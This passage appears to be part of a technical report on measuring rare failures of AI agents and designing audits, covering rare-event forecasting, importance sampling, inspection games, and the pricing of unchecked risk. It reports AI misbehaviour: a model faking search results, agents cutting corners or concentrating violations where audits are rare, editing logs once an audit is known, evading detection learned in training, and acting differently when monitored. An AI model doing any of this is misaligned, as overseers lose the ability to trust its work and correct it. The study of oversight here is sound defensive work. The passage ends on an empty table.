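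The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, a 21-fold underestimate. Using the previous model's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have given an underestimate of about threefold.

The forecast assumes that the simulation behaves like the real product and that future conversations resemble past ones. To test the first assumption separately, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Users' requests were the same in both cases, so any difference came from the simulation, which accounted for most of the large errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A developer can run this check before a release by replaying the current model on its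 own traffic, but the check can't measure how users will change their requests once they have the new model.

Simulation is harder for agents, because their tools depend on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools, with access to the original run, a copy of the code and a database of past tool responses. Another model, asked to pick the real run from each pair of real and simulated runs, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra information, the figure was 11.6%.

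Even at this scale, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A new kind of misbehaviour has to be more common than that to be discovered. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 messages. To be confident of at least ten appearances, they needed an expected count of 20, which means a rate of one in 35,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

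### Extrapolating from the worst queries

A query that produces a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly look safe in a single test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore measure the probability p that each query produces the behaviour. They then use the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest p in a much larger set of queries.

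They first convert each probability to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises with p. Let s(n) be the score that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the logarithm of this share falls in a straight line at high scores:

ln(1/n) = a × s(n) + b, so s(n) = −(ln n + b)/a.

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set, extends the line to a larger n, and converts the result back with p = e^(−e^(−s)). Jones and colleagues call this the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution the maxima then follow.

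In terms of probabilities, the line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose an overseer tests 1,000 queries. One in 100 has a failure probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and the worst has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4, so the forecast keeps halving it (here a = −3.32 and b = −14.3):

| Number of queries | Failure probability of the worst | Basis |
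|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10% | Forecast |

Running each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly produce no failure. If users send 100,000 such queries once each, the same curve predicts about a one in three chance of at least one failure.

Repeated sampling can't measure a probability of 10⁻⁸ in practice. In most experiments, Jones and colleagues instead calculated the probability that the model assigns to one particular harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. This calculation leaves out answers that give the same information in different words. They also ran a smaller test with repeated sampling, and many of the tails were still roughly straight.

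The main tests used 100,000 machine-written queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. When the method used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. Over a wider range of settings, the share was 72% and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large.

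The Gumbel forecasts were too low 34% of the time, so a developer who acted on them without a safety margin would be too optimistic that often. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

The extrapolation works only if the line stays straight beyond the test data. An overseer can check this by fitting the line to a small part of a large set of queries and predicting the rest, as Jones and colleagues did. Their largest sets had about 100,000 queries, so the method is untested on billions. It would also miss a hidden trigger. If an agent misbehaves only when an invoice contains a certain phrase, and no test invoice contains it, the ten highest scores carry no information about the trigger.

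The test queries must also come from the same source as future queries. Splitting the test data can't show whether this assumption holds, and attackers who learn from failed attempts will violate it.

### Importance sampling

An overseer can also use an altered model that fails often, then correct for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model produces output x, and let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 otherwise. The failure probability is

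Σ p(x)h(x).

Let q(x) be the probability that the altered model produces x. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) gives

Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

This is the average of [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x) over outputs drawn from the altered model. The overseer can sample from the altered model, give each harmful output the weight p(x)/q(x), and divide the sum of these weights by the number of samples. The correction works like inverse-probability weighting in an audit.

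Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 times and the altered model gives it half the time. Each harmful answer from the altered model then gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 samples from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which matches the original model's rate. With 500 samples from the original model, the overseer would have a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answer.

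In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) create the altered model by steering. They compute the average difference between the model's activations on safe and unsafe examples, then add it to the activations while the model writes. To keep the two models similar, they mix the altered model's token probabilities with the original's and switch back to the original after the first few tokens.

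One study tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always picked the most probable next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling to produce matching estimates, and could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

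The evidence is weaker for the rarest failures. The comparison used 10,000 direct samples per request, and a failure with a probability of one in 10,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing in them. Angell and colleagues left out requests for which direct sampling found no failures. They also report far smaller probabilities, including one of about one in 200 billion, that direct sampling couldn't confirm.

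The method assumes that the altered model produces every important kind of failure reasonably often. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes what happens when it doesn't. Suppose the original model has two kinds of harmful answer, A and B, each with a probability of 0.00005. The altered model gives A half the time but B only once in 100,000 answers. The estimate is still correct on average over many experiments, but in 99.5% of experiments with 500 samples, B never appears and the estimate is about half the true value. In the rest, each B has a weight of 5 and adds 5/500 = 0.01 to the estimate, which is a hundred times the true total.

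An overseer can check whether a few samples carry most of the total weight, which is a warning sign, but this check doesn't work if B never appears, because the other weights look normal. It is better to repeat the estimate with models altered in different ways, since one of them may produce B more often. A sample of ordinary failures from real use would also help, if the overseer has one.

The judge that labels outputs as harmful can cause a larger error than sampling. If it wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, a true failure rate of one in 10,000 will look like 11 in 10,000. Importance sampling estimates how often the judge would flag the original model's answers, so its estimate includes the judge's false alarms as well as the real failures.

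An estimate for one prompt may also be a poor predictor for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues used a separate model to write 25 harmless rewordings of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the worst rewording raised the probability of a harmful answer by the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. An overseer therefore needs estimates for many prompts, and could then use them as the scores in a Gumbel-tail forecast.

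The experiments so far cover only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. For an agent, the weight of a run is the product of the ratios at each step. If each ratio is 2 or 1/2, the weights of 20-step runs can range from about one millionth to one million, and a few runs may determine the estimate. Steering also requires access to the model's parameters, so a company that rents its agent from a provider can't use it.

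### Searching for severe failures in stages

Some methods find rare failures without a separate unsafe model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) samples only from the original model and periodically moves the sampling budget to partial answers that look likely to end in failure, judging by the model's internal activations. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman et al., 2026) repeatedly rewrites the end of a text and tends to keep the more unusual versions. The paper demonstrates this on a small model that writes children's stories, where the rare event is a story that is very hard to read.

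RARETRAP, from Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs only the model's responses, so it also works through a provider's interface. It splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. If reaching severity level 3 requires passing levels 1 and 2, then

P(level 3) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × P(level 3, given level 2).

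The method estimates each factor separately:

1. Draw 1,000 random prompts and measure how severe each response is.
2. Set the first level so that the most severe 10% pass, and keep those 100 prompts.
3. Make small random changes to the kept prompts to produce 900 more. If a change drops the response below the level, go back to the previous version.
4. Set the next level at the top 10% of the new set, and repeat until the target severity is within reach.
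5. Multiply the shares.

Eshra and colleagues used this to measure how often models produce extremely long responses, which waste compute. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target was 20,000 tokens:

| Response length | Share of the current set that reaches it |
|---|---|
| 878 tokens | 10% |
| 1,719 tokens | 10% |
| 8,118 tokens | 10% |
| 20,000 tokens | 33.5% |

The product is 0.1³ × 0.335 = 0.0335%, or about one in 3,000. This estimate took 3,700 queries. Direct sampling with the same number of queries would have found only about one such response, which is too few for a useful estimate.

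This probability applies only to the prompts that RARETRAP draws. The method starts from 200 random numbers and turns them into 40 tokens using the vocabulary of a small language model, the surrogate. This gives every prompt a definite probability and makes small changes possible, but few users would type the resulting strings. Eshra and colleagues say that their figures are not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in use.

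The estimate depends heavily on the choice of surrogate. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the probability of a 20,000-token response was 54.5% when the prompts came from its own vocabulary and 0.93% when they came from Qwen3 0.6B's. Models can still be meaningfully compared if they all receive the same prompts. With Qwen3 0.6B as the surrogate, the probability ranged from 0.13% to 100% across ten open models.

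For a more relevant figure, the invoicing company could define a distribution of invoices from its own records, with realistic amounts, suppliers and errors. It could then measure severity by the amount overpaid and search for overpayments above $50,000. The accuracy of the estimate would depend on how closely that distribution matches real invoices, which the company could check against new ones.

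The search also needs a measure that rises gradually as a run gets closer to failure. Whether an agent leaks the customer database is a yes-or-no outcome, so it has no intermediate levels. A judge's suspicion score might provide them, but only if nearly harmful runs score higher than ordinary ones.

RARETRAP also assumes that small changes to severe cases can lead to all the other important severe cases. If the worst failures come from a few unusual invoices whose neighbours look harmless, the search can discard those neighbours at an early level and never reach the failures. Eshra and colleagues ran the search five times in each of four settings, and the average estimate fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling in every setting. They do not claim that the estimates are accurate for much rarer events, where repeated searches could agree because they all miss the same region.

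Random sampling is another problem in the tests of commercial models. The theory assumes that a prompt always gets the same response, but these tests used the providers' default settings, which sample responses at random. A prompt can therefore pass a level because of one unusually long reply.

### Kinds of failure that nobody has seen

A severity score or a definition of harm covers only failures that someone thought of. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) gives software testers a way to estimate how likely the next test is to reveal something new. The method comes from ecologists, who use it to estimate how many animals belong to species they haven't yet recorded.

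Sort n independent observations into kinds, and let f₁ be the number of kinds that appeared exactly once. The probability that the next observation is of a new kind is then about

f₁/n.

To see why, pick one of the n observations at random and imagine that it came last. It would have been new only if no other observation was of the same kind, and the chance of picking such an observation is f₁/n. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed this estimator during their wartime codebreaking.

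Böhme applied it to a fuzzer, a program that tests software by running it on random inputs. Each kind was a different path through the code of an image-processing library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the chance was 0.8 in a million.

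For the invoicing company, suppose a month of random audits covers 3,000 trajectories, and reviewers sort the failures into 12 kinds, four of which appear only once. The chance that the next trajectory contains a new kind of failure is about 4/3,000, or 0.13%. At 5,000 trajectories a day, the company should expect about seven a day to contain a kind of failure its reviewers have never seen. This figure is rough because it is based on only the four kinds that appeared once.

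If no kind of failure had appeared exactly once, the formula would give zero, which is too optimistic. The zero-failure bound still applies to any single kind that hasn't appeared, so that kind could occur in up to 0.1% of trajectories.

The total number of kinds is harder to estimate. A common formula adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already found, where f₂ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly twice. The company's estimate would be 12 + 16/4 = 16 kinds. In Böhme's example, the fuzzer had found 4,944 paths after 12 hours, and the formula predicted a total of about 6,370. After 24 hours the prediction fell to about 5,200, which was too low, because the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week.

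*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues that the number of undiscovered security flaws is essentially unlimited, partly because no general procedure can list them all. The discovery probability can still be low. If the undiscovered kinds have probabilities of 0.1%, 0.05%, 0.025% and so on without end, together they affect only 0.2% of cases. The discovery probability is therefore more useful to an overseer than the number of undiscovered flaws.

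The main objection is that test inputs often aren't independent. Böhme's fuzzer kept inputs that had found new paths and made variations of them, so the probability of each path changed during the test. Böhme argues that this bias shrinks as discoveries slow down, and the estimates got more accurate over time in tests on six programs. But early forecasts can be far off. Ten minutes into one test, a related formula predicted that the share of code covered would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% in the next five minutes, but it rose to 83.3%.

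Test cases for agents can have a similar problem. Suppose the company generates ten test invoices from each of 300 templates, and all ten from a template always fail in the same way. Every observed kind of failure then appears at least ten times, so f₁ is zero even if the next template would reveal a new kind. Counting templates instead of invoices fixes this. A random audit of real records avoids the problem, at least for those records.

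The company can test the estimate by predicting how many new kinds of failure next month's audits will find and then counting them. Attackers are harder to predict, and *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to those who have no more resources than the tester and no better tools. A more capable attacker may find a new kind of failure much sooner than estimated.

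## Agents that respond to being checked

The methods so far assume that checking doesn't change how often an agent acts badly. An agent that misreads a smudged invoice will do so whether or not anyone checks afterwards, but other bad actions depend on the chance of a check. A firm that rents out AI agents may cut corners where its customers rarely look, and training may strengthen shortcuts that nobody penalises. Audits can then prevent bad actions as well as count them, but a failure rate measured under one audit policy may not hold under another.

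### The inspection game

Economists study this problem with the inspection game, in which one player can break a rule and the other can pay to check. Suppose the invoicing company rents its agents from an outside provider. The contract requires a fraud check that costs the provider $2 per trajectory, so skipping it gains g = $2. If the company audits that trajectory, it charges a penalty of p = $100. An audit costs the company c = $20, and catching a skipped check is worth r = $400 to it. In the version used by Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, the payoffs are as follows, with the provider's first:

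| | Company audits | Company does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Provider skips the check | g − p, r − c | g, 0 |
| Provider complies | 0, −c | 0, 0 |

The penalty must be larger than the gain, and the reward for a catch larger than the cost of an audit.

If the company audits each trajectory with probability a, skipping the check earns the provider g − ap on average, while complying earns nothing. Skipping therefore stops paying when

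a = g/p.

Here that is 2%, or 100 of the 5,000 daily trajectories, which happens to be the company's whole budget for thorough checks.

Imperfect audits raise the threshold. If an audit detects a share s of violations and wrongly penalises a share f of good trajectories, an agent that complies also risks a penalty, and the threshold becomes g/((s − f)p). With 90% detection and 10% false alarms, the company would have to audit 2.5% of trajectories instead of 2%.

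No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the company never audits, the provider always skips the check, so the company does better by auditing everything. The provider then always complies, so the audits waste money and the company stops. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options, so some violations and some inspections always remain. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) states the same result for a more general version of the game.

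The provider is indifferent when a = g/p. If it skips the check with probability v, an audit earns the company vr − c on average, so the company is indifferent when

v = c/r.

With these figures, the company audits 2% of trajectories and the provider skips the check on 5%.

### Why a higher penalty may not reduce violations

The equilibrium violation rate, c/r, does not depend on the penalty. Suppose the company doubles the penalty to $200. The 2% audit rate is now more than enough to make skipping unprofitable, and violations fall below 5%. Audits then catch too few violations to cover their cost, so the company audits less. It stops cutting back at 1%, where skipping breaks even again, and the violation rate returns to 5%. In the end, the higher penalty only halves the number of audits.

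In this model, cheaper audits reduce violations. If the cost of an audit fell from $20 to $10, the equilibrium violation rate would fall from 5% to 2.5%.

The result depends on the company auditing only when each audit pays for itself. If it can commit to an audit rate in advance, a higher penalty helps. Suppose the penalty is $110 and the company commits to 100 random audits a day. Skipping then saves the provider $2 but costs it an average of $2.20 in penalties, so it complies. The company now spends $2,000 a day on audits that find nothing, and someone will eventually propose cutting them. If the provider expects that, the audits stop deterring it even before they are cut.

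Learning can also change the result. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated finite groups of citizens and inspectors who copy more successful peers. Random fluctuations eventually left each group with a single strategy. Crime was more likely to die out when the penalty was either high or only slightly above the gain from crime, and least likely when the penalty was in between. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty no longer mattered. Copies of one AI model don't learn by imitating more successful copies, so it's unclear which of these results would apply to them.

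### Many small violations and one large one

If an overseer audits each trajectory independently with probability a, the chance of catching at least one of k violations in separate trajectories is

1 − (1 − a)^k.

For a 2% audit that detects every violation it examines, this gives:

| Trajectories with a violation | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 50 | 64% |
| 149 | 95% |

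A provider that skips the fraud check on 5% of 5,000 daily trajectories commits 250 violations a day, and the company has a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of them that day. Spot checks are therefore good at exposing repeated violations, and are especially useful if a single catch ends the contract.

Random audits are weak against a single severe violation. If one diverted payment gains $50,000, a 2% audit deters it only with a penalty above $2.5 million, which many providers couldn't pay. If the largest possible penalty is $100,000, the company would have to audit half of the payments that offer such a gain. For a given maximum penalty, the audit probability should rise in proportion to the gain. This is another reason to check irreversible payments first, and before the money leaves, since a penalty doesn't bring it back.

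The unit of audit determines what counts as one violation. If the company samples whole trajectories at 2%, fifty bad actions in the same trajectory have a 2% chance of discovery. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trusting What You Cannot See* that a cheater facing random checks does best to concentrate violations in as few places as possible. Sampling single actions at 2% would restore the 64% chance of discovery, provided that each bad action is recognisably bad on its own.

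### When many claimants share one audit budget

An audit budget that deters one agent may fail against many at once. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) analyse this in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* for people or firms that make claims, such as applicants for a US benefit limited to those with few assets. Each claimant has a true type but may report a false one, and reporting a higher type brings a larger payment. The overseer commits to a rule, known to the claimants, for how often to audit each reported type. An audited liar pays a penalty at least as large as the payment. Where several equilibria are possible, the analysis assumes the worst one for the overseer.

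Suppose 1,000 claimants can each receive $100 or $200, 300 are entitled to the higher payment, and the penalty for a false claim is $1,000. Lying gains $100, so it is no longer profitable on average once the chance of an audit reaches 10%. If everyone is honest, 40 audits are enough to deter lying, because they cover 13% of the 300 claims for $200. But if all 1,000 claim $200, the same 40 audits cover only 4% of the claims, and lying is profitable. Both situations are equilibria, and the overseer can't choose which one occurs.

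To rule out the bad one, she needs enough audits to deter a lie when everybody is lying. Das and colleagues prove that universal over-claiming remains an equilibrium under any audit rule if the budget is at most

n × (highest payment − second-highest payment)/(penalty for a false highest claim),

where n is the number of claimants. In the example, this is 100 audits.

With a larger budget, their algorithm finds the best rule in time proportional to the square of the number of types. The overseer sets audit rates for the mix of claims she wants, and threatens to spend the whole budget on the highest claims if too many arrive. She has to know how many claimants of each type there are, and some of them may still lie under the best rule. In a related version with a price per audit instead of a budget, Das and colleagues prove that a higher penalty never hurts the overseer. If the penalty doubles,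 she can halve the audit rates and spend less without changing any claimant's incentives.

All of this assumes perfect audits, which detect every false claim they examine and never penalise an honest one. If audits in the example caught only 90% of lies, the threshold would rise from 100 audits to 111. Das and colleagues leave noisy verification, which is the normal case for AI agents, to future work.

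The crowding effect probably carries over to AI agents. Suppose a company's screen flags 300 trajectories a day and the company audits 40 of them. If a model update raises the number flagged to 1,000 and the company still audits 40, the chance that a flagged trajectory is audited falls from about 13% to 4%. Agents that run the same model are likely to change together, so an overseer should budget for days when far more trajectories than usual are flagged.

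### Inspecting only after a cheap signal

A provider may also cheat by running a cheaper model than the strong one the customer is paying for. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer who can't see which model was used. She first gets a cheap signal of quality, such as the length of the answer, and then decides whether to pay for a closer inspection. The provider's payment depends on what she finds. This resembles a cascade, but its purpose is to change which model the provider runs.

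The best contract is easy to compute when there are only a few models to choose from, or when the two evaluations are independent and the customer wants the most expensive model. In general, even finding a contract within a constant factor of the best is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist.

If the customer inspects at random, and can commit to an inspection probability and promise any payment, there is usually no best contract. She can always halve the probability of inspection and double the bonus for passing it, which halves her inspection costs and leaves the provider's expected payment the same. Repeating this drives her inspection costs towards zero, but the contract then promises a very large bonus with almost no chance of being paid. The formula g/p has the same defect, since a large enough penalty would justify almost no audits. Saig and colleagues prove that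 a best contract does exist if inspection can only reduce the payment, or if the customer can't commit to a probability and so must be willing to inspect when the time comes.

One study calculated contracts from benchmark data on three older OpenAI models. Under the best contract, the customer paid $0.03 for a long answer without inspecting it. The customer inspected short answers and paid $0.47 for each one judged better than a reference answer. Assuming a good answer was worth $2, the customer's expected net benefit was $1.00, which was 14% more than under the closest contract without selective inspection. No real provider took part, and the figure assumes that providers would choose models purely by expected profit.

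### Whether an AI system can be penalised

It's less obvious how to penalize an AI model than a provider, which can lose money. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists three kinds of sanction: a lower reward or trust score, the loss of tools or permissions, and exclusion from some or all transactions. An overseer can also roll an agent back to an earlier version.

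The case for penalties is strongest during training. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, say that a model has an incentive towards a behaviour only if the training signal makes that behaviour more probable. This definition doesn't require the model to want anything or think about punishment. Idowu and colleagues cite a simulation in which pricing programs learned to keep prices high together. A penalty for prices above the market average sharply reduced this behaviour, and a large penalty almost eliminated it.

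Agarwal and colleagues apply the inspection game to two models, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides which answers to challenge. The solver gets extra reward for a persuasive wrong answer. In equilibrium, the audit rate is that extra reward divided by the gap between the solver's reward for a good verdict and its punishment for a bad one, which is g/p again. The solver's error rate depends only on the auditor's rewards. If the auditor is also penalized for false alarms, errors become more common. In the invoicing example, a $100 cost for each audit of a good trajectory, on top of the $20, would raise the equilibrium violation rate from 5% to 24%.

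This equilibrium isn't generally stable in training, so Agarwal and colleagues change the rewards as the two models learn. In their experiment, the solver wrote a program or declined, and the auditor could write a test meant to expose a bug. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had worked well.

| Training method | Wrong programs, as a share of all samples |
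|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9% |
| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |
| Both trained, fixed right-or-wrong reward | 60.8% |
| Both trained, fixed detailed rewards | 59.8% |
| Both trained, changing rewards | 28.6% |

The last figure is 52% below the best of the other methods. On a separate set of 400 problems, the error rate was 56.8%, compared with 84.0% under the fixed right-or-wrong reward, but the solver also declined much more often and solved fewer problems overall. The size of the effect is uncertain because each method had only one training run, on a 7-billion-parameter model. The comparison also doesn't test whether a stronger penalty alone would weaken the auditor.

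The solver's tendency to decline to answer is an example of over-deterrence, which Idowu and colleagues list among the objections to sanctions. In another of Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, a solver trained alone with a reward for declining learned to decline almost everything.

Another objection is that a penalty has to reach whatever produced the bad action. Idowu and colleagues note that a harmful outcome is hard to trace to particular weights or training episodes. A developer can also copy a penalised agent or change it slightly, then release it under a new name with a clean record.

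Rare audits also make poor training signals. Suppose every run in a batch of 100 takes a forbidden shortcut and the overseer audits each run with 2% probability. She has a 13% chance of catching none of them, and training on the batch would then reward the shortcut. More training averages out such misses, but it can't correct for violations that the overseer never recognises. Training may then teach the model to avoid detection, since that loses less reward than giving up the shortcut.

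A model with fixed weights doesn't learn from a penalty unless someone retrains it or the penalty appears in its prompt or memory. Removing its access to the payment tool still prevents harm, and a rollback may too, but both limit the agent rather than deter it. An overseer shouldn't rely on g/p for such an agent without evidence that its behaviour depends on the chance of an audit.

She could test this by having the company tell some randomly chosen runs that audits are rare and others that they are common, then audit both groups at the same rate. An 80% chance of detecting a drop in violations from 5% to 2.5% would take about 900 audits per group, or 18 days of the company's budget. A null result would suggest treating audits of that agent purely as measurement.

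### Selecting audits after the action is fixed

The threshold g/p assumes that the agent can't tell which actions the overseer will check. If the company audits every fiftieth trajectory, it still audits 2%, but an agent that keeps count needs to behave well only on those to avoid penalties. The other 98% have an audit probability of zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter violations there.

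A limited number of audits should also be spread unpredictably over time. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) analyses an inspector with fewer inspections than periods, facing someone who may attempt several violations. In equilibrium, both sides randomise in each period while the inspector has some inspections left but fewer than the remaining periods. If the company uses all 100 audits before lunch and the agent can find this out, the audits won't deter it in the afternoon.

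Randomly choosing which actions to check isn't enough if the agent can learn the choice before it acts. The overseer should therefore choose after the agent can no longer change the action. She also has to lock the log before choosing, because an agent that learns of an audit and can still edit its log may remove the evidence.

Jin and colleagues built a system that makes a cloud company record its work before the customer chooses which parts to check. The customer pays the company to train or run a model. The company divides the computation into blocks and sends the customer a cryptographic hash of the data at each block's edges. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data change. The customer then chooses blocks, and secure hardware recomputes them and compares the results with the record. In one of their examples, a customer who checks ten of 1,000 blocks has about a 65% chance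 of detecting a cheater who tampered with 100 of them. Recording the hashes slowed the training of a 14-billion-parameter model by 11% to 28%, depending on block size.

Jin and colleagues advise checking only after the whole job is finished, because earlier checks can reveal how the customer selects blocks. For payments, a check at that point may come too late. The company can instead have the agent submit a final payment order, lock the order, and only then draw a random number to decide whether to check it before releasing the money. This keeps the selection hidden and still lets the check stop a bad payment, but it adds a short delay.

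### How a measured miss rate goes out of date

In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reported that many properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening. A Chinese news report on the work, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that models sometimes behave differently when they are being monitored. A miss rate measured on an older model is therefore likely to be too low for a newer one. It may also be too low for the same model in real use if the model could recognise the test, as in simulated deployments.

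The miss rate can rise even if the monitor and the agent's abilities stay the same. Suppose a monitor catches every payment to a fake supplier but catches no duplicate payments. If the agent makes 90 payments to fake suppliers and 10 duplicate payments a day, the monitor misses 10% of bad payments. The provider then retrains the agent on the cases the monitor caught, and payments to fake suppliers fall to 9 a day while duplicates stay at 10. The monitor now misses 10 of 19 bad payments, or 53%.

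The retraining still cut the number of bad payments from 100 to 19. But if the company keeps assuming a 10% miss rate, it will see nine flagged payments and infer that one more got through, when in fact ten did.

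## Putting a price on unchecked actions

Some bad actions will get past whatever checks the invoicing company runs. To decide whether to keep the agents running, the company needs to know how much loss it is accepting. The price of residual risk is the expected loss from bad actions that went unchecked or wrongly passed a check, plus a margin for uncertainty.

### Expected loss

In the notation used for ranking checks (pᵢ for the chance that action i is bad, Lᵢ for the loss if it is, and s for the share of bad actions that a check stops), the expected loss is

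Σ pᵢLᵢ over unchecked actions + Σ pᵢ(1 − s)Lᵢ over checked actions.

If 0.1% of all actions are bad and the company thoroughly checks all 1,000 irreversible actions and 1,000 ordinary ones, the 98,000 unchecked actions cost it an average of $19,600 a day. Bad actions that the checks miss cost another $5,020, almost all of it from irreversible actions, for a total of $24,620.

However, the company doesn't know the 0.1% figure, and even if it did, some days would be much worse than average. The margin has to cover both the uncertainty about that figure and the bad days.

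### A day when the checks find nothing

Suppose the company checks 2,000 actions and finds no bad ones, and assume for now that its checks make no mistakes. The table gives the 95% upper bound on the expected loss from the remaining actions.

| Plan | Irreversible actions | Ordinary actions |
|---|---|---|
| Check 2,000 random actions | $6.8 million | $29,000 |
| Check all 1,000 irreversible actions and 1,000 random ordinary ones | $0 | $59,000 |

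A random sample of 2,000 includes only about 20 irreversible actions. The zero-failure bound for 20 clean checks is 13.9%, which comes to $6.8 million when applied to the 980 unchecked irreversible actions at $50,000 each. The second plan removes this term. It raises the bound for ordinary actions because it checks fewer of them, but each puts only $200 at risk.

The $6.8 million mostly reflects how little the company knows. If 0.1% of irreversible actions were bad, the 980 unchecked ones would cost $49,000 a day on average. If the company assumed that irreversible actions are bad no more often than ordinary ones, all 2,000 clean checks would count towards one rate, and the bound for both kinds together would be about $102,000. That assumption lowers the price by $6.7 million, so the company should have evidence for it, especially because an attacker who wants money would probably target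 the irreversible payments.

Imperfect checks bring back some of the risk under the second plan. If one of the 1,000 irreversible actions is bad and the check misses one bad action in ten, there is a 10% chance that the company finds nothing, so a clean result can't rule out one bad action at 95% confidence. The check would miss two bad actions only 1% of the time, so the bound is one bad irreversible action, or $50,000. The bound for ordinary actions rises to $65,000.

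Adding these bounds gives $115,000, but the chance that both hold could be as low as 90%. Using 97.5% confidence for each raises the total to about $130,000. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. If the check never detects a certain kind of fraud, any number of such payments could have passed.

### Averages, upper bounds and worst outcomes

The simplest way to price the 980 unchecked irreversible actions is to use the observed failure rate, but this makes the price too low. The observed rate is zero after 20 clean checks, so the price would be $0. However, $6.8 million may be far too high for an agent with a good history.

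A prior offers a way to use that history. It is a probability distribution over the failure rate that the company chooses before it sees the results. A convenient family is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. After n clean checks, the average estimate of the failure rate is

a/(a + b + n).

With a = b = 1, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, and 20 clean checks bring the average to 1/22, or 4.5%. With a = 1 and b = 999, the prior average is 0.1%, and the same 20 checks barely change it. This second prior is equivalent to starting with a = b = 1 and then seeing 998 clean checks.

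The company can charge for the average rate, for a rate that it is 95% sure the true one doesn't exceed, or for the average of the worst 5% of possibilities. Financial firms call the last of these expected shortfall. These are the resulting prices for the 980 unchecked irreversible actions:

| Prior | Average | 95% upper bound | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rate equally likely | $2.2 million | $6.5 million | $8.4 million |
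| As if 998 earlier checks were clean | $48,000 | $144,000 | $192,000 |

The choice of prior changes the average price 46-fold. After 1,000 clean checks of randomly chosen irreversible actions, the average prices under the two priors would differ by only a factor of two. A company that relies on a favourable prior should therefore be able to show the earlier checks that support it, from the same version of the agent doing similar work.

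The table covers only uncertainty about the rate. With the favourable prior, the company expects about one bad irreversible action a day, so its daily loss also depends on chance. With chance included, the company can be 95% sure of losing no more than $200,000 in a day, and it loses an average of about $255,000 on the worst 5% of days.

The average loss is a reasonable price for ordinary actions, because the company takes 99,000 of them a day and can easily absorb a $200 loss. An upper bound on the loss is better for deciding whether to trust a new agent, because it stays high until there is evidence that the agent is reliable. The average of the worst outcomes suits actions whose losses could bankrupt the company.

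### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If a new invoice layout confuses one copy, it may confuse all of them on the same day.

Suppose 0.1% of irreversible actions are bad and nobody checks any of the 1,000 a day. The average loss is $50,000 a day whether the actions fail independently or all fail together on one day in a thousand, but the bad days are very different:

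| | Average day | Loss that 95% of days don't exceed | Average of the worst 5% of days |
|---|---|---|---|
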